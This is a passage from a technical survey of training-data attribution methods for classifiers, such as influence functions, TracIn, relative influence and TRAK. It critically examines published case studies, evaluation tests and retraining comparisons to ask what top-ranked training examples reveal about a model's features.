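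Koh and Liang also showed the two most helpful photographs for each model. They concluded that Inception had learned the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the support vector machine had only matched photographs superficially.

The conclusion about the support vector machine is sound, but the ranking wasn't needed to reach it. The kernel depends only on pixel distance, so training photographs far from the test image by that measure can hardly affect the prediction. The conclusion about Inception rests on two photographs of clownfish, and two such photographs usually share a colour, a pattern and a background.

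The weak link between influence and pixel distance also doesn't show that the model learned what is distinctive about clownfish. Pixel distance depends heavily on where the fish is in the picture. A crude model that measured only how much orange a photograph contains would ignore position, so its influences would have little to do with pixel distance either. It would still rank clownfish highly, though it would have learned only that they are orange.

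Inception also did not learn to detect stripes or anemones from the 1,800 photographs, because its lower layers were frozen. ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories include anemone fish, another name for clownfish, so the network could probably tell clownfish from other fish before Koh and Liang's training began.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a more direct reason to distrust what people see in an influential photograph. Koh and Liang altered a single training photograph so slightly that its pixels, once rounded to the usual 256 levels, stayed the same. They then retrained only the last layer. With one altered photograph per prediction, they flipped 335 of the 591 correct predictions. In the output of the frozen layers, the change was about as large as the average distance between a training photograph and the centre of its class. Unlike ordinary photographs, these were altered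 specifically to cause errors. Still, two photographs that look identical to a person had very different effects on the same model, so what a person sees in them cannot explain the difference.

The comparison between the models is more convincing. Both were trained on the same photographs and classified the test photograph correctly, but different training photographs influenced each prediction. Random variation in training probably does not explain this, because a support vector machine and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights each have a single best solution. A clear difference on one test photograph is enough to show that the two models do not use the data in the same way.

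### Why a dog can help to classify a fish

One of Inception's most helpful photographs shows a dog, which fits the search for shared features less well than any other part of the experiment. The photograph helps by giving the model an example of something that isn't a fish, which the formula for logistic regression allows.

Suppose the last layer has one feature, shagginess, and a constant term. Shagginess averages 0.5 over the training photographs with a variance of 0.25, and the test fish has a value of 0. If the model is about equally unsure of every photograph, giving extra weight to a dog with shagginess $d$ changes the score for "fish" on the test photograph in proportion to

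$$-\left(1 + \frac{(d-0.5)(0-0.5)}{0.25}\right) = 2(d-1)$$

The 1 inside the bracket is a shift of all scores towards "dog". The fraction is a tilt, because the model also learns to count shagginess more strongly against "fish". For a moderately shaggy dog, with $d = 0.8$, the shift is larger and the fish's score falls by 0.4 units. For a very shaggy dog, with $d = 1.5$, the tilt is larger and the score rises by 1 unit. The helpful dogs are therefore the ones least like the fish. This agrees with Koh and Liang's result, in which the model represented the helpful dog very differently from the test fish.

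In such a photograph, it makes sense to look for a contrast with the fish, not a shared feature, but this leaves just as many candidates. A dog on a sofa differs from a clownfish in fur, colour, outline and the absence of water, and the ranking doesn't show which of these differences made the photograph influential.

A helpful example from another class may not always provide a contrast. In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2022) saved every update to a network's weights during training on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each update contributed to a layer's output for a given picture. For one late layer, the most influential pictures came from a mix of classes. They traced this to large updates at the start of training, before the network had learned anything. Some of those pictures may have ranked high mainly because the network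 saw them early. Pfahler and Morik also suggest a more informative kind of example from another class, one that the network misclassified during training and then had to learn to classify correctly.

The lists also changed with the layer. For one picture of a truck, an early layer's list consisted of trucks photographed from a similar angle, a middle layer's list included many cars, and a later layer's list had trucks photographed from many angles. Someone who saw only the early layer's list might name the viewing angle as the feature, but would probably not think of it from the later layer's list alone.

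The ranking also depends on the method used. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) again used the dog and fish task with Inception v3, with a photograph of a white dog as the test point. It compared influence functions and representer points with a new method, which looks for a smallest set of training points whose removal would change the decision. The new method tended to select other white dogs, while the two older ones selected more varied dogs, including a black one. Some of the helpful dogs appeared on more than one list, but the helpful fish tended to differ between methods, so any explanation of what the model learned about dogs from a particular fish would depend on the method.

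### Untidy digits

A small 2023 experiment, posted online, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a plain network that takes the pixels as one long list. The experimenter estimated influence with an approximate inverse Hessian and looked at the top-ranked training digits for a number of test digits. The ranking seemed to reveal something different here, because the top-ranked digits were usually sloppier or less clear than average. They bore some resemblance to the test digit, but they didn't all have its label.

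A reader suggested in a comment on the post that, if each kind of digit forms a cluster, the influential digits lie on the edges of the clusters, where one kind of digit resembles another. An example would be a sloppy 4 that could almost be a 9. On this explanation, the ranking shows where the network's boundaries between digits lie, and sloppiness is not a feature it uses to recognise digits.

The explanation is plausible, and much of it follows from how the score is calculated. Unclear digits have more influence because the network makes larger errors on them, and they resemble the test digit because part of the score compares the training and test inputs. A network that recognised digits by their loops and one that recognised them by their slanted strokes could both produce lists of untidy digits.

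For some test digits every score was close to zero, as one would expect when the network is nearly certain of its answer, because the test error multiplies every score. The experimenter left those cases out of the examples shown, which probably tilted the selection towards test digits that the network found difficult. The search also covered only part of the training data, so it may have missed the most influential training digits.

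One could check how much of the sloppiness comes from the size of the errors by ranking the same digits again with the gradient cosine, which ignores gradient length. If the untidy digits dropped out of the lists, their large errors had put them there. If they stayed, the boundary explanation would need other support, such as the kinds of mistakes the network makes on them.

### Chameleons, broccoli and politicians

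Pruthi and colleagues illustrated TracIn with a much larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. They showed five test photographs, each with three helpful and three harmful training photographs. The helpful ones mostly had the same label as the test photograph. The harmful ones gave an idea of what might confuse the network. Those for a church were castles, those for a Boston bull terrier were French bulldogs, and those for a wheel included magnifying glasses and spotlights.

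The harmful photographs for a chameleon were the most suggestive. One showed an agama, a related lizard, but others showed broccoli and jackfruit. The network may have linked these to the chameleon by their green colour, their bumpy surface, or a background they share with a chameleon among leaves. If colour is responsible, recolouring the chameleon brown should make the network treat it as less similar to broccoli. If the background is responsible, cutting the chameleon out and placing it on a plain surface should have that effect. Pruthi and colleagues ran no such test and drew no conclusion about colour. They presented the examples as applications and wrote that their section was not meant as an evaluation.

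Before picking the examples for these lists, they removed all training photographs that the network misclassified. Such photographs have large gradients, so they turn up as strongly helpful or harmful for many unrelated test photographs. Removing them is sensible if the aim is to find something specific to the chameleon, but the photographs that remain are no longer the ones with the highest scores. When Pruthi and colleagues applied the same filter to text, they said they did it to find "a clearer pattern".

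The scores also came from the last layer alone, at three checkpoints from 90 rounds of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make TracIn's estimates less accurate. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, they found a larger share of deer and frogs with a checkpoint from round 30, and more trucks with one from round 150. They attributed this to the network learning different classes at different times.

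Their text example is easier to examine because the candidates for a shared feature are words. They trained a simple classifier to sort 560,000 encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The test entry was about Manuel Azaña, a prime minister and later president of Spain, whom the classifier correctly put under "office holder". The three most harmful training entries described artists (a Polish Renaissance poet, an American pop singer and an Irish musician), and all three entries contain the word "politician". The poet and the singer were also politicians, and the musician is a politician's son.

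Pruthi and colleagues took this as evidence that the data contain a correlation between politicians and artists. The three entries support that claim about the data, but they do not establish that the classifier relies on the word "politician". The word does not occur in Azaña's entry, so the four texts do not all share it. The classifier may treat "politician" and "prime minister" as related, or it may respond to the dates and places of birth with which biographies begin. Deleting the word from the three artists' entries and training again would help to decide between these explanations, and would be far easier than removing the green from a photograph.

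The network misclassified only one of their five ImageNet examples, calling a microphone a "band-aid". The most helpful training photographs showed microphones of a different style. They suggested that adding photographs of microphones similar to the misclassified one might fix the error. This could work even if nobody found out which aspect of the style had confused the network.

### Insects and their backgrounds

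The idea of explaining a classifier's errors with influential examples predates both papers. Kabra, Robie and Branson (2015), in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, wanted to help biologists who train their own classifiers to recognise fruit fly behaviour. They defined the influence of an example by training twice, with the example labelled positive and then negative, and comparing the two predictions for the test point. Leave-one-out retraining instead removes the example.

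Training twice for every example would be too slow for interactive use, so Kabra and colleagues approximated influence. Their classifiers used boosting, which combines the votes of many simple rules, such as whether one measurement exceeds a threshold. To estimate one example's influence on another, they compared the votes of a large pool of such rules on the two examples. If most of the rules treat two examples alike, changing the label of one will probably change the prediction for the other. This reasoning works best for training examples near the boundary between the classes, where they also expected most labelling errors.

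Researchers explained the method with an imagined error, in which a classifier mistook a ceiling fan for a chair. The mistake would be baffling until one saw that the most influential training photographs showed chairs with fan-shaped bases. They also examined real errors among 28 categories of insects in ImageNet, placing each misclassified photograph next to the four training photographs closest to it by their measure. In all the cases they showed, the misclassified insect and its neighbours had similar backgrounds.

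Kabra and colleagues wrote that this "anecdotally" suggests that the classifier makes strong use of the background. They added that using the background is often reasonable, because many insects live only in particular habitats. Their caution was justified, because they had selected the cases and did not compare the neighbours with other photographs of the same insects. If most photographs of dragonflies have a blurred green background, four chosen at random would share one too. The classifier also used features from a separate deep network, so the similar backgrounds may partly reflect what that network had learned from its own training data.

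Their findings about labels are better supported, because someone could check the examples by eye. While labelling the "body turns" of flies, they noticed that their own definition had drifted and that they had given very similar movements opposite labels. To correct the labels, they used their method to find the training examples closest to a misclassified video frame. They removed 95 labelled examples from a set of 2,854 and added 125 new ones. On new video frames where the old and new classifiers disagreed, the error rate fell from 80% to 20%. These were mostly difficult frames, so the figures don't describe the classifier's general accuracy. In the insect photographs, the method also ranked many ladybirds mislabelled as leaf beetles at the top of a list, where a volunteer trained in entomology could identify them.

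An expert can confirm that a training example is mislabelled by looking at it, as with a photograph of a ladybird labelled "leaf beetle". The expert can also see that two photographs have similar backgrounds, but looking at more photographs will not establish whether the classifier uses the background.

### How often such readings are right

These cases don't show how often the method works. Even if somebody read the features correctly for five out of five randomly chosen test photographs, a method that worked only 55% of the time would produce that result about once in twenty attempts. If the same person had looked through fifty photographs and published the five clearest, a method that worked 10% of the time could produce the same result. Nobody knew the right answer in the cases described here, so even the individual successes are uncertain.

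Pfahler and Morik called the interpretation of individual training examples "very subjective", and proposed plotting how much each class as a whole had contributed. Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, named subjectivity and cherry-picking as major challenges for explanation methods. They tested influence functions and representer points on a task with a known answer, finding labels that they had deliberately flipped. In one data set with 10% of the labels flipped, checking the tenth of the data with the highest training loss found 94% of the flipped labels. The best ranking by influence functions found 84%, and representer points found about as many as random selection.

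Finding wrong labels tests the scores, however, and a score can do well on that test just by picking out points with large errors. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) used influence functions to look for misleading patterns in the training data of text classifiers, which is closer to the question of features. Measuring how often a reader names the right feature requires knowing beforehand what the classifier relies on. Koh and Liang came close to this with a model of hospital readmissions. They had removed most of the children from the training data themselves, so they knew which patients were behind the model's errors.

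## Tests of the rankings themselves

Researchers test rankings in two main ways. They check whether the top-ranked training points look like a sensible explanation, or they retrain the classifier on altered training data and compare the result with the scores. Neither test requires knowing which features the classifier uses, so both work on ordinary classifiers. Different scores do well on the two tests, and a ranking can do well on both without containing any information about the particular classifier.

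### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that a ranking should pass before anyone uses it as an explanation. One of these, the randomisation test, compares the ranking from a trained classifier with the ranking from the same model with random parameters. A random model has learned nothing, so the two rankings should have little in common. The test measures this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Pixel similarity fails with a correlation of exactly 1 because it does not use the classifier.

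The class test requires the top-ranked training point to have the label that the classifier predicts for the test point. For the subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained the classifier to tell them apart. One merged class might contain cats, ships and frogs. If the test point is a cat, the top-ranked training point must also be a cat, even though the classifier never received that label.

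The tests used six data sets: two of images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), two of text (questions and news headlines) and two of numerical tables. The classifiers were logistic regressions and neural networks. Each test ran ten times with 500 test points per run, and the table gives average success rates.

| Score | Same class | Same hidden subclass | Randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | passed |
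| Cosine of last-layer representations | 0.888 | 0.636 | passed |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 | passed |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | passed |
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 | failed |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | passed |

The averages combine very different results from different data sets. Relative influence passed the class test for 99% of the questions with a neural network, but for only 12% of CIFAR-10 images with a small convolutional network, where picking at random would pass for about 10%. The gradient cosine passed for at least 99% in both cases. But even the gradient cosine passed the subclass test for only 43% of images with that CIFAR-10 network.

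Someone looking for shared features usually reads several examples, so a stricter version of the tests, which requires all ten top-ranked training points to match, is more relevant. With the same CIFAR-10 network, gradient cosine passed the stricter class test for 92% of test images but the subclass test for only 1%, so nearly every top-ten list contained at least one picture of a different kind of object. The subclass result depends heavily on the data, and the pass rate for handwritten digits was 86%.

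### The same outliers on every list

The influence function fails the class test mainly because a few training points with very large gradients top the list for unrelated test points. To see how this happens, write $\phi(z) = H^{-1/2}g$ for the gradient of $z$ adjusted by the inverse Hessian. The influence score is then the dot product of $\phi(z_{\text{test}})$ and $\phi(z)$. Let $z_i$ be a training point that would make a good explanation, and $z_j$ an outlier. Hanawa and colleagues show that the outlier ranks higher whenever

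$$\|\phi(z_i)\| < \|\phi(z_j)\|\,\cos\big(\phi(z_{\text{test}}),\phi(z_j)\big)$$

This happens because the score of $z_i$ can never exceed $\|\phi(z_{\text{test}})\|\,\|\phi(z_i)\|$, even if $\phi(z_i)$ points in the same direction as $\phi(z_{\text{test}})$. An outlier whose vector is 50 times as long as $\phi(z_i)$ needs a cosine of just above 0.02 to outrank it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training images with such long vectors were rare, but the influence function ranked only those images first.

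One of the test headlines was about John Kerry's growing poll lead in California. The influence function's top training example was a sports story about the death of a Greek judo competitor. The gradient cosine's top example was a headline about a Reuters poll that put George Bush two points ahead of Kerry. Comparing only the input texts, without using the classifier, gave the same headline. Although this headline looks like a much better explanation than the judo story, its ranking does not show whether the classifier used any of the words it shares with the test headline ("Reuters", "poll", "lead" and "Kerry").

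In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often the same outliers recur. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and used an influence function to find the most helpful training digit for each of 10,000 test digits. It returned only 2,704 different training digits. The model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17, so most of the digits offered as explanations were ones it got wrong.

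Their remedy, relative influence, limits how much the model as a whole may change. Suppose each training point may be reweighted by any amount $\epsilon$, as long as the parameters move by no more than $\delta$. Which training point can then change the test loss most? Reweighting $z$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}g\|$, so the largest allowed weight change is $\delta/\|H^{-1}g\|$. Multiplying this by the influence of $z$, and dropping $\delta$ because it is the same for every point, gives

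$$\text{relative influence} = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g}{\|H^{-1}g\|}$$

Hanawa and colleagues used a second version, which limits the expected change in the model's losses instead and divides by $\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1}g}$. Both versions give higher scores to training points that affect this test point more than they affect everything else. With the first version, the 10,000 test digits had 8,582 different top training digits. The model gave the correct labels of those training digits an average probability of 0.93.

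A score normalised in this way no longer estimates the effect of removing a training point. Suppose removing an outlier would raise the test loss by 0.010 and move the parameters by 10 units, while removing an ordinary photograph would raise the loss by 0.004 and move them by 1 unit. Relative influence ranks the ordinary photograph first, although removing the outlier would raise the loss two and a half times as much.

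In practice, relative influence may be only slightly worse at finding the training examples that most affect the test loss. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training digit and retrained the logistic regression. The test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 with the influence function's choices and 0.0084 with those of relative influence, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. Removing relative influence's choices moved the parameters about a tenth as far. Someone looking for mislabelled data would still want the original ranking, because they are looking for outliers.

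Features are usually easier to read from the normalised list. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess the language of a surname from its letters. For the Russian name Vasyukov, relative influence returned six names ending in "kov", including Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov. The influence function returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. The first list suggests that the network relies on the ending, which is plausible, but most of the names also share the letters "yukov". Only tests with altered names could show which letters matter.

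Relative influence removes the effect of gradient length, but it still did little better than chance in Hanawa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so long gradients do not explain every failure. Barshan and colleagues reported sensible lists for a different small network on the same images. The results may differ because the two groups approximated the inverse Hessian differently, in which case the quality of a list would depend on a technical choice that its reader never sees.

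### What the class test measures

Hanawa and colleagues call the class and subclass tests minimum requirements for plausibility, meaning that users should find the explanation convincing. They treat only the randomisation test as a test of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does. They defend the class test by arguing that "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog" looks illogical. They cite research showing that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and argue that an explanation that looks like a mistake will make users ignore even a correct prediction. They accept that some users would find a frog a reasonable explanation of why a cat counts as an animal, but say that others would not.

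An example of the other class may have shaped the boundary between the classes, as Koh and Liang's helpful dog may have done. If retraining showed that such a dog mattered most, a correct ranking would put it first and fail the same-class test. A method that picks a random training photograph with the predicted label would pass every time. The subclass test is harder to pass this way, but it assumes that the classifier distinguishes the subclasses. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the networks' representations, and found fairly clear clusters for digits and questions but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and news. A low subclass score on CIFAR-10 could therefore occur because the network doesn't separate the subclasses well, even if the ranking is correct.

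The gradient cosine also has an advantage on the class test, because its formula favours training points with the test point's label. For a two-class logistic regression, the score depends only on the labels and the inputs. A model that relies on stripes and one that relies on the reef therefore get exactly the same ranking for a photograph that both call a fish. Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test could not detect this insensitivity to the model, because the original data sets all have at least four classes. In deep networks, the score does depend on what the network has learned, through its representations.

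Both sides are right about different uses. Reassuring a user requires examples that the user will accept. For discovering features, the influence function's low score is a concern because the function repeats many of the same examples for different inputs. A list that is much the same for a cat, a truck and a frog cannot reveal anything specific to the cat, even if every influence score on it is accurate. A high score on the class test removes this concern but does not show that the listed examples affected the prediction.

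### Comparing scores with retraining

Retraining can test whether the highly ranked training examples had an effect. Koh and Liang removed individual training points, trained a convolutional network for handwritten digits further without them, and measured the change in test loss. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.86. The network had about 2,600 parameters, which is tiny for an image classifier.

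In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison for larger networks. They started with a network that classifies iris flowers from a few measurements and is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual influences was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. In another experiment, widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Since the Hessian was exact, the low correlations come from the influence formula itself.

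For image networks, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a middling loss. They then removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
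|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not run | not run |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each correlation is based on one test image and 40 training images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The overall decline as networks get deeper is clearer. Weight decay had no consistent effect in these larger networks. Training without it lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.35 for the small network, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

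Accuracy also varied between test images. For the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on which test digit Basu and colleagues chose. Someone who reads a single list cannot tell whether the estimates are accurate for their test image. The estimates were also more accurate for the top-ranked training digits than for digits further down, which is somewhat reassuring because readers look only at the top. However, the main comparisons retrained only for training points that the formula had ranked highly, so they could not detect an influential image that the formula had missed.

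For ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried, but the measured influences were also unreliable. When they trained the full network for two more rounds without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of photographs to get a measurable effect. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues also re-examined the fragility experiments, looking at both the estimates and the validation procedures.

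Rankings can also change when the test image changes slightly, because every score depends on the test gradient, which changes with the image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that, in a simple network, the scores become more sensitive to small changes in the input as the number of input values grows. Photographs have many thousands of pixel values, so two versions of a clownfish photograph that look identical to a person might produce different lists, and a feature read from one list might be absent from the other.

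### An answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the match with retraining is poor, but dispute that this makes influence functions wrong. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch may end at a different solution from retraining that starts at the trained parameters.
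- **Damping.** Damping the Hessian also holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
- **Unfinished training.** Retraining continues to improve the fit to all the other data, which has nothing to do with the removed point.
- **Linearisation.** The formula treats the response to removal as proportional to the change in weight.
- **Solver.** In large networks, software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

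The last two are errors of calculation. The first three arise because the formula describes a different event from retraining. Bae and colleagues measured all five in networks for several tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and found that the first three accounted for most of the mismatch.

They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. In the notation used here, its parameters are

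$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on training point $i$ has moved from its original value. For the usual classification loss, keeping $D_i$ small amounts to training on the network's own original predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters near their old values. Roughly, the calculation removes what the trained network learned from one photograph while changing as little else as possible.

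Influence functions estimate this new quantity well. Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on handwritten digits and removed 20 random training points from each. The influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and of 0.52 to 0.99 with the new quantity. A correlation over only 20 points can easily be off by 0.2, but the gap here is far larger.

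The papers disagree about some details. Basu and colleagues found that continuing training from the trained parameters gives much the same result as retraining from scratch, but Bae and colleagues found a considerable difference. Bae and colleagues also saw no strong effect of depth. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Basu and colleagues removed the training points with the highest estimated influence, while Bae and colleagues removed random points, which usually have much smaller effects.

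Later work has largely adopted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a response to the poor practical performance of the original form. Bae and colleagues built the new quantity from the approximations in the formula, so close agreement between the two shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the quantity is useful. They argue that it is useful for finding mislabelled examples, a task that does not require knowing the exact effect of retraining.

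Finding features is a more demanding use. Suppose hundreds of photographs taught the network to use the reef. The new quantity measures the effect of making the network forget one photograph while keeping its predictions on all the others fixed, so the reef feature barely changes. The score can indicate which photographs the finished network's answer is sensitive to, but a claim about the origin of a feature requires knowing what the network would have learned from different data, and the score is little evidence of that.

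### Exact order and broad separation

The TRAK method tries to make influence estimates practical for large networks. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a correction for leaving out one point. It also averages over several trained networks. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, derived how much error the three main steps introduce.

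True influences differ in size between two extreme cases. Let $B$ be the length of the vector of true parameters, which the theory assumes to be large. If the test point is identical to a training point, that point's influence is of the order of $B^2/n$. If the test point is independent of the training data, every influence is at most of the order of $B/n$, ignoring small factors. In both cases, the error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence. Random projection can add another substantial error. The leave-one-out correction adds very little.

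The exact order of the training points can therefore change greatly, but a gap remains between the large and small scores. Projecting from $d$ parameters to $k$ numbers multiplies the large score by $k/d$ and the small ones by $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $B = 100$ and $k/d = 1/100$, a hundredfold gap becomes a tenfold one. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK reliably separates strong influences from weak ones, and their experiments confirm that it does not preserve the exact ranking.

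This supports interpreting the top-ranked photographs as a group, but not asking why the third ranks above the thirtieth. The proof for identical points does not cover the usual case, in which a new photograph, say of a clownfish, resembles some training photographs but is identical to none of them. The main theorems also assume fewer parameters than training points, whereas image networks commonly have more.

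### Do similar pictures do just as well?

For predicting the effects of retraining, a much simpler method is a strong competitor. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) ranked training images purely by their similarity to the test image, considering only images of the same class. They measured similarity with a separate network trained without labels to represent images. To compare two images, they trained a small linear classifier to separate the test image from all the others in its class, which gives more weight to its unusual features.

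Singla and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each one, they removed the top-ranked training images, retrained, and looked for the smallest removal that changed the prediction. Removing up to 1,280 images changed the prediction for 55% of the test images, compared with 31% for datamodels fitted to 10,000 trained networks and 28% for TRAK with 20 networks. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks did better than all three. In a second test, they changed the labels of the top-ranked images instead of removing them. Fewer than 30 wrong labels changed the prediction for 47% of the test images, close to the 50% for the largest datamodels and well above TRAK's 20% with 100 networks.

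This contradicts the earlier finding by Ilyas and colleagues that closeness in a network's representation is a poor guide to influence. Part of the difference comes from the choice of representation. Singla and colleagues found that representations from a network trained with labels did worse than those from most networks trained without them, and that restricting the ranking to one class was critical. The number of images removed also matters. Five hundred images are a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class, so the test measures the effect of a large group. When Barshan and colleagues removed single digits from the training set of a logistic regression, removing the nearest neighbour changed the test loss by 0.0048, less than half as much as removing the digit selected by the influence function.

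The success of the similarity ranking means that predicting the effects of retraining is no evidence that a list reflects a particular classifier's features. The network that produced the ranking had no access to the classifier, its parameters or its predictions, so the ranking would stay the same if a classifier that relies on stripes were replaced with one that relies on the reef. The ranking does well when judged by retraining, and it would pass the class test by construction whenever the classifier is right, but it would fail the randomisation test completely.

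Removing similar training images does not show which of their shared features the classifier uses. Removing several hundred images that resemble a clownfish removes orange bodies, white stripes, anemones and blue water together, so the prediction changes whichever of these the classifier relied on. Singla and colleagues take their results to support the intuition that visually similar training images affect a prediction most. On a more favourable interpretation, these images are influential because the classifier uses some of what makes them look alike.

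Later papers distinguish similarity from influence. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) found that ready-made image representations identify the training images behind a generated picture well above chance. It also states that visual similarity is not the same as influence, and trains the representations further for attribution. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) similarly trains a representation so that its similarity scores better reflect the model's predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training texts by similarity in the model's own representation and explicitly does not claim that they influenced the output.

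In the most extensive direct comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 scores on seven language models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on the similarity of text representations. When one score was used to predict which of two training texts another score would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 75% only for scores of the same kind. They caution that simpler classification tasks may give different results.

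If the same holds for image classifiers, two lists could do equally well in a removal test and contain mostly different photographs, because many photographs can support the same prediction and removing any of several large groups may be enough to change it. A reader could then name stripes from one list and blue water from the other, and the retraining scores would give no reason to prefer either. A simple precaution is to compare the list with one from a ranking that ignores the classifier, such as Singla and colleagues' similarity ranking. If the same feature stands out in both, it may only be a property of photographs that resemble the test image.

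## Experiments with features planted in the training data

A planted feature might be a hospital's tag in the corner of every radiograph with a certain diagnosis. After training a classifier on these images, the experimenter confirms that it relies on the tag, usually by adding the tag to images of other classes and counting how many predictions change. Ranking the training points by influence to see whether the tag can be identified from the top ones makes sense only after this check.

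This design also avoids a weakness of retraining tests. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) point out in *quanda* that random variation between training runs dominates those tests in realistic deep networks. Their software toolkit includes ready-made tests with altered data sets and trained models, so that different rankings can be compared on the same task.

Results from a planted feature still need to be compared with a baseline. If all ten top-ranked radiographs carry the tag, but so does every radiograph of that class, a method that returned random members of the class would do just as well.

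### Four children in the hospital records

Koh and Liang created their known feature by removing data. They trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Each record had 127 features, including an indicator for children under ten. Only 3 of the 24 children had returned. They deleted the records of 20 children who had not, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The retrained model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

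They picked one of these misclassified children at random and calculated the influence of every training patient. The four children remaining in the training set each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful.

Four young diabetics may have more in common than their age, such as their treatment or a short medical history. To separate these possibilities, Koh and Liang used a second score, which estimates how the test loss would respond to a small change $\delta$ in the features of one training point. Changing a training point amounts to removing the old version and adding the new one, so the estimate uses the difference between their gradients:

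$$\text{change in test loss} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The bracketed term is the rate at which the training point's gradient changes with each of its features. For the four children, the child indicator had by far the largest effect.

Koh and Liang compared this with the usual practice of looking at the model's coefficients, which did not reveal the problem because 14 features had larger coefficients than the child indicator. That baseline is weak. A linear model adds up each coefficient times the patient's value for that feature, so the natural way to explain one child's prediction is to list these products. Many of the 14 features may have been zero for that child and so contributed nothing to the prediction.

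The ranking worked so clearly partly because only 4 of the 20,000 patients had the feature, and the theory predicts high influence for rare features. If 5,000 patients had shared it, no group of four would have stood out. The experimenters also knew that children were the problem, and they chose a child as the test patient.

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) turned the case into a general test for image classifiers. They marked some of the training images of one class, trained a network, and added the same mark to test images from the other classes. For each test image that the network now assigned to the marked class, a ranking passed if its top training image carried the mark. Marked images made up 3% of the training data, so a random ranking would pass 3% of the time. The data sets had ten classes of roughly equal size, so about 30% of the marked class carried the mark.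 A ranking that placed images from the marked class first, whether or not they carried the mark, would therefore pass about 30% of the time. A pass rate well above that would show that the ranking was sensitive to the mark itself.

### Word overlap in pairs of sentences

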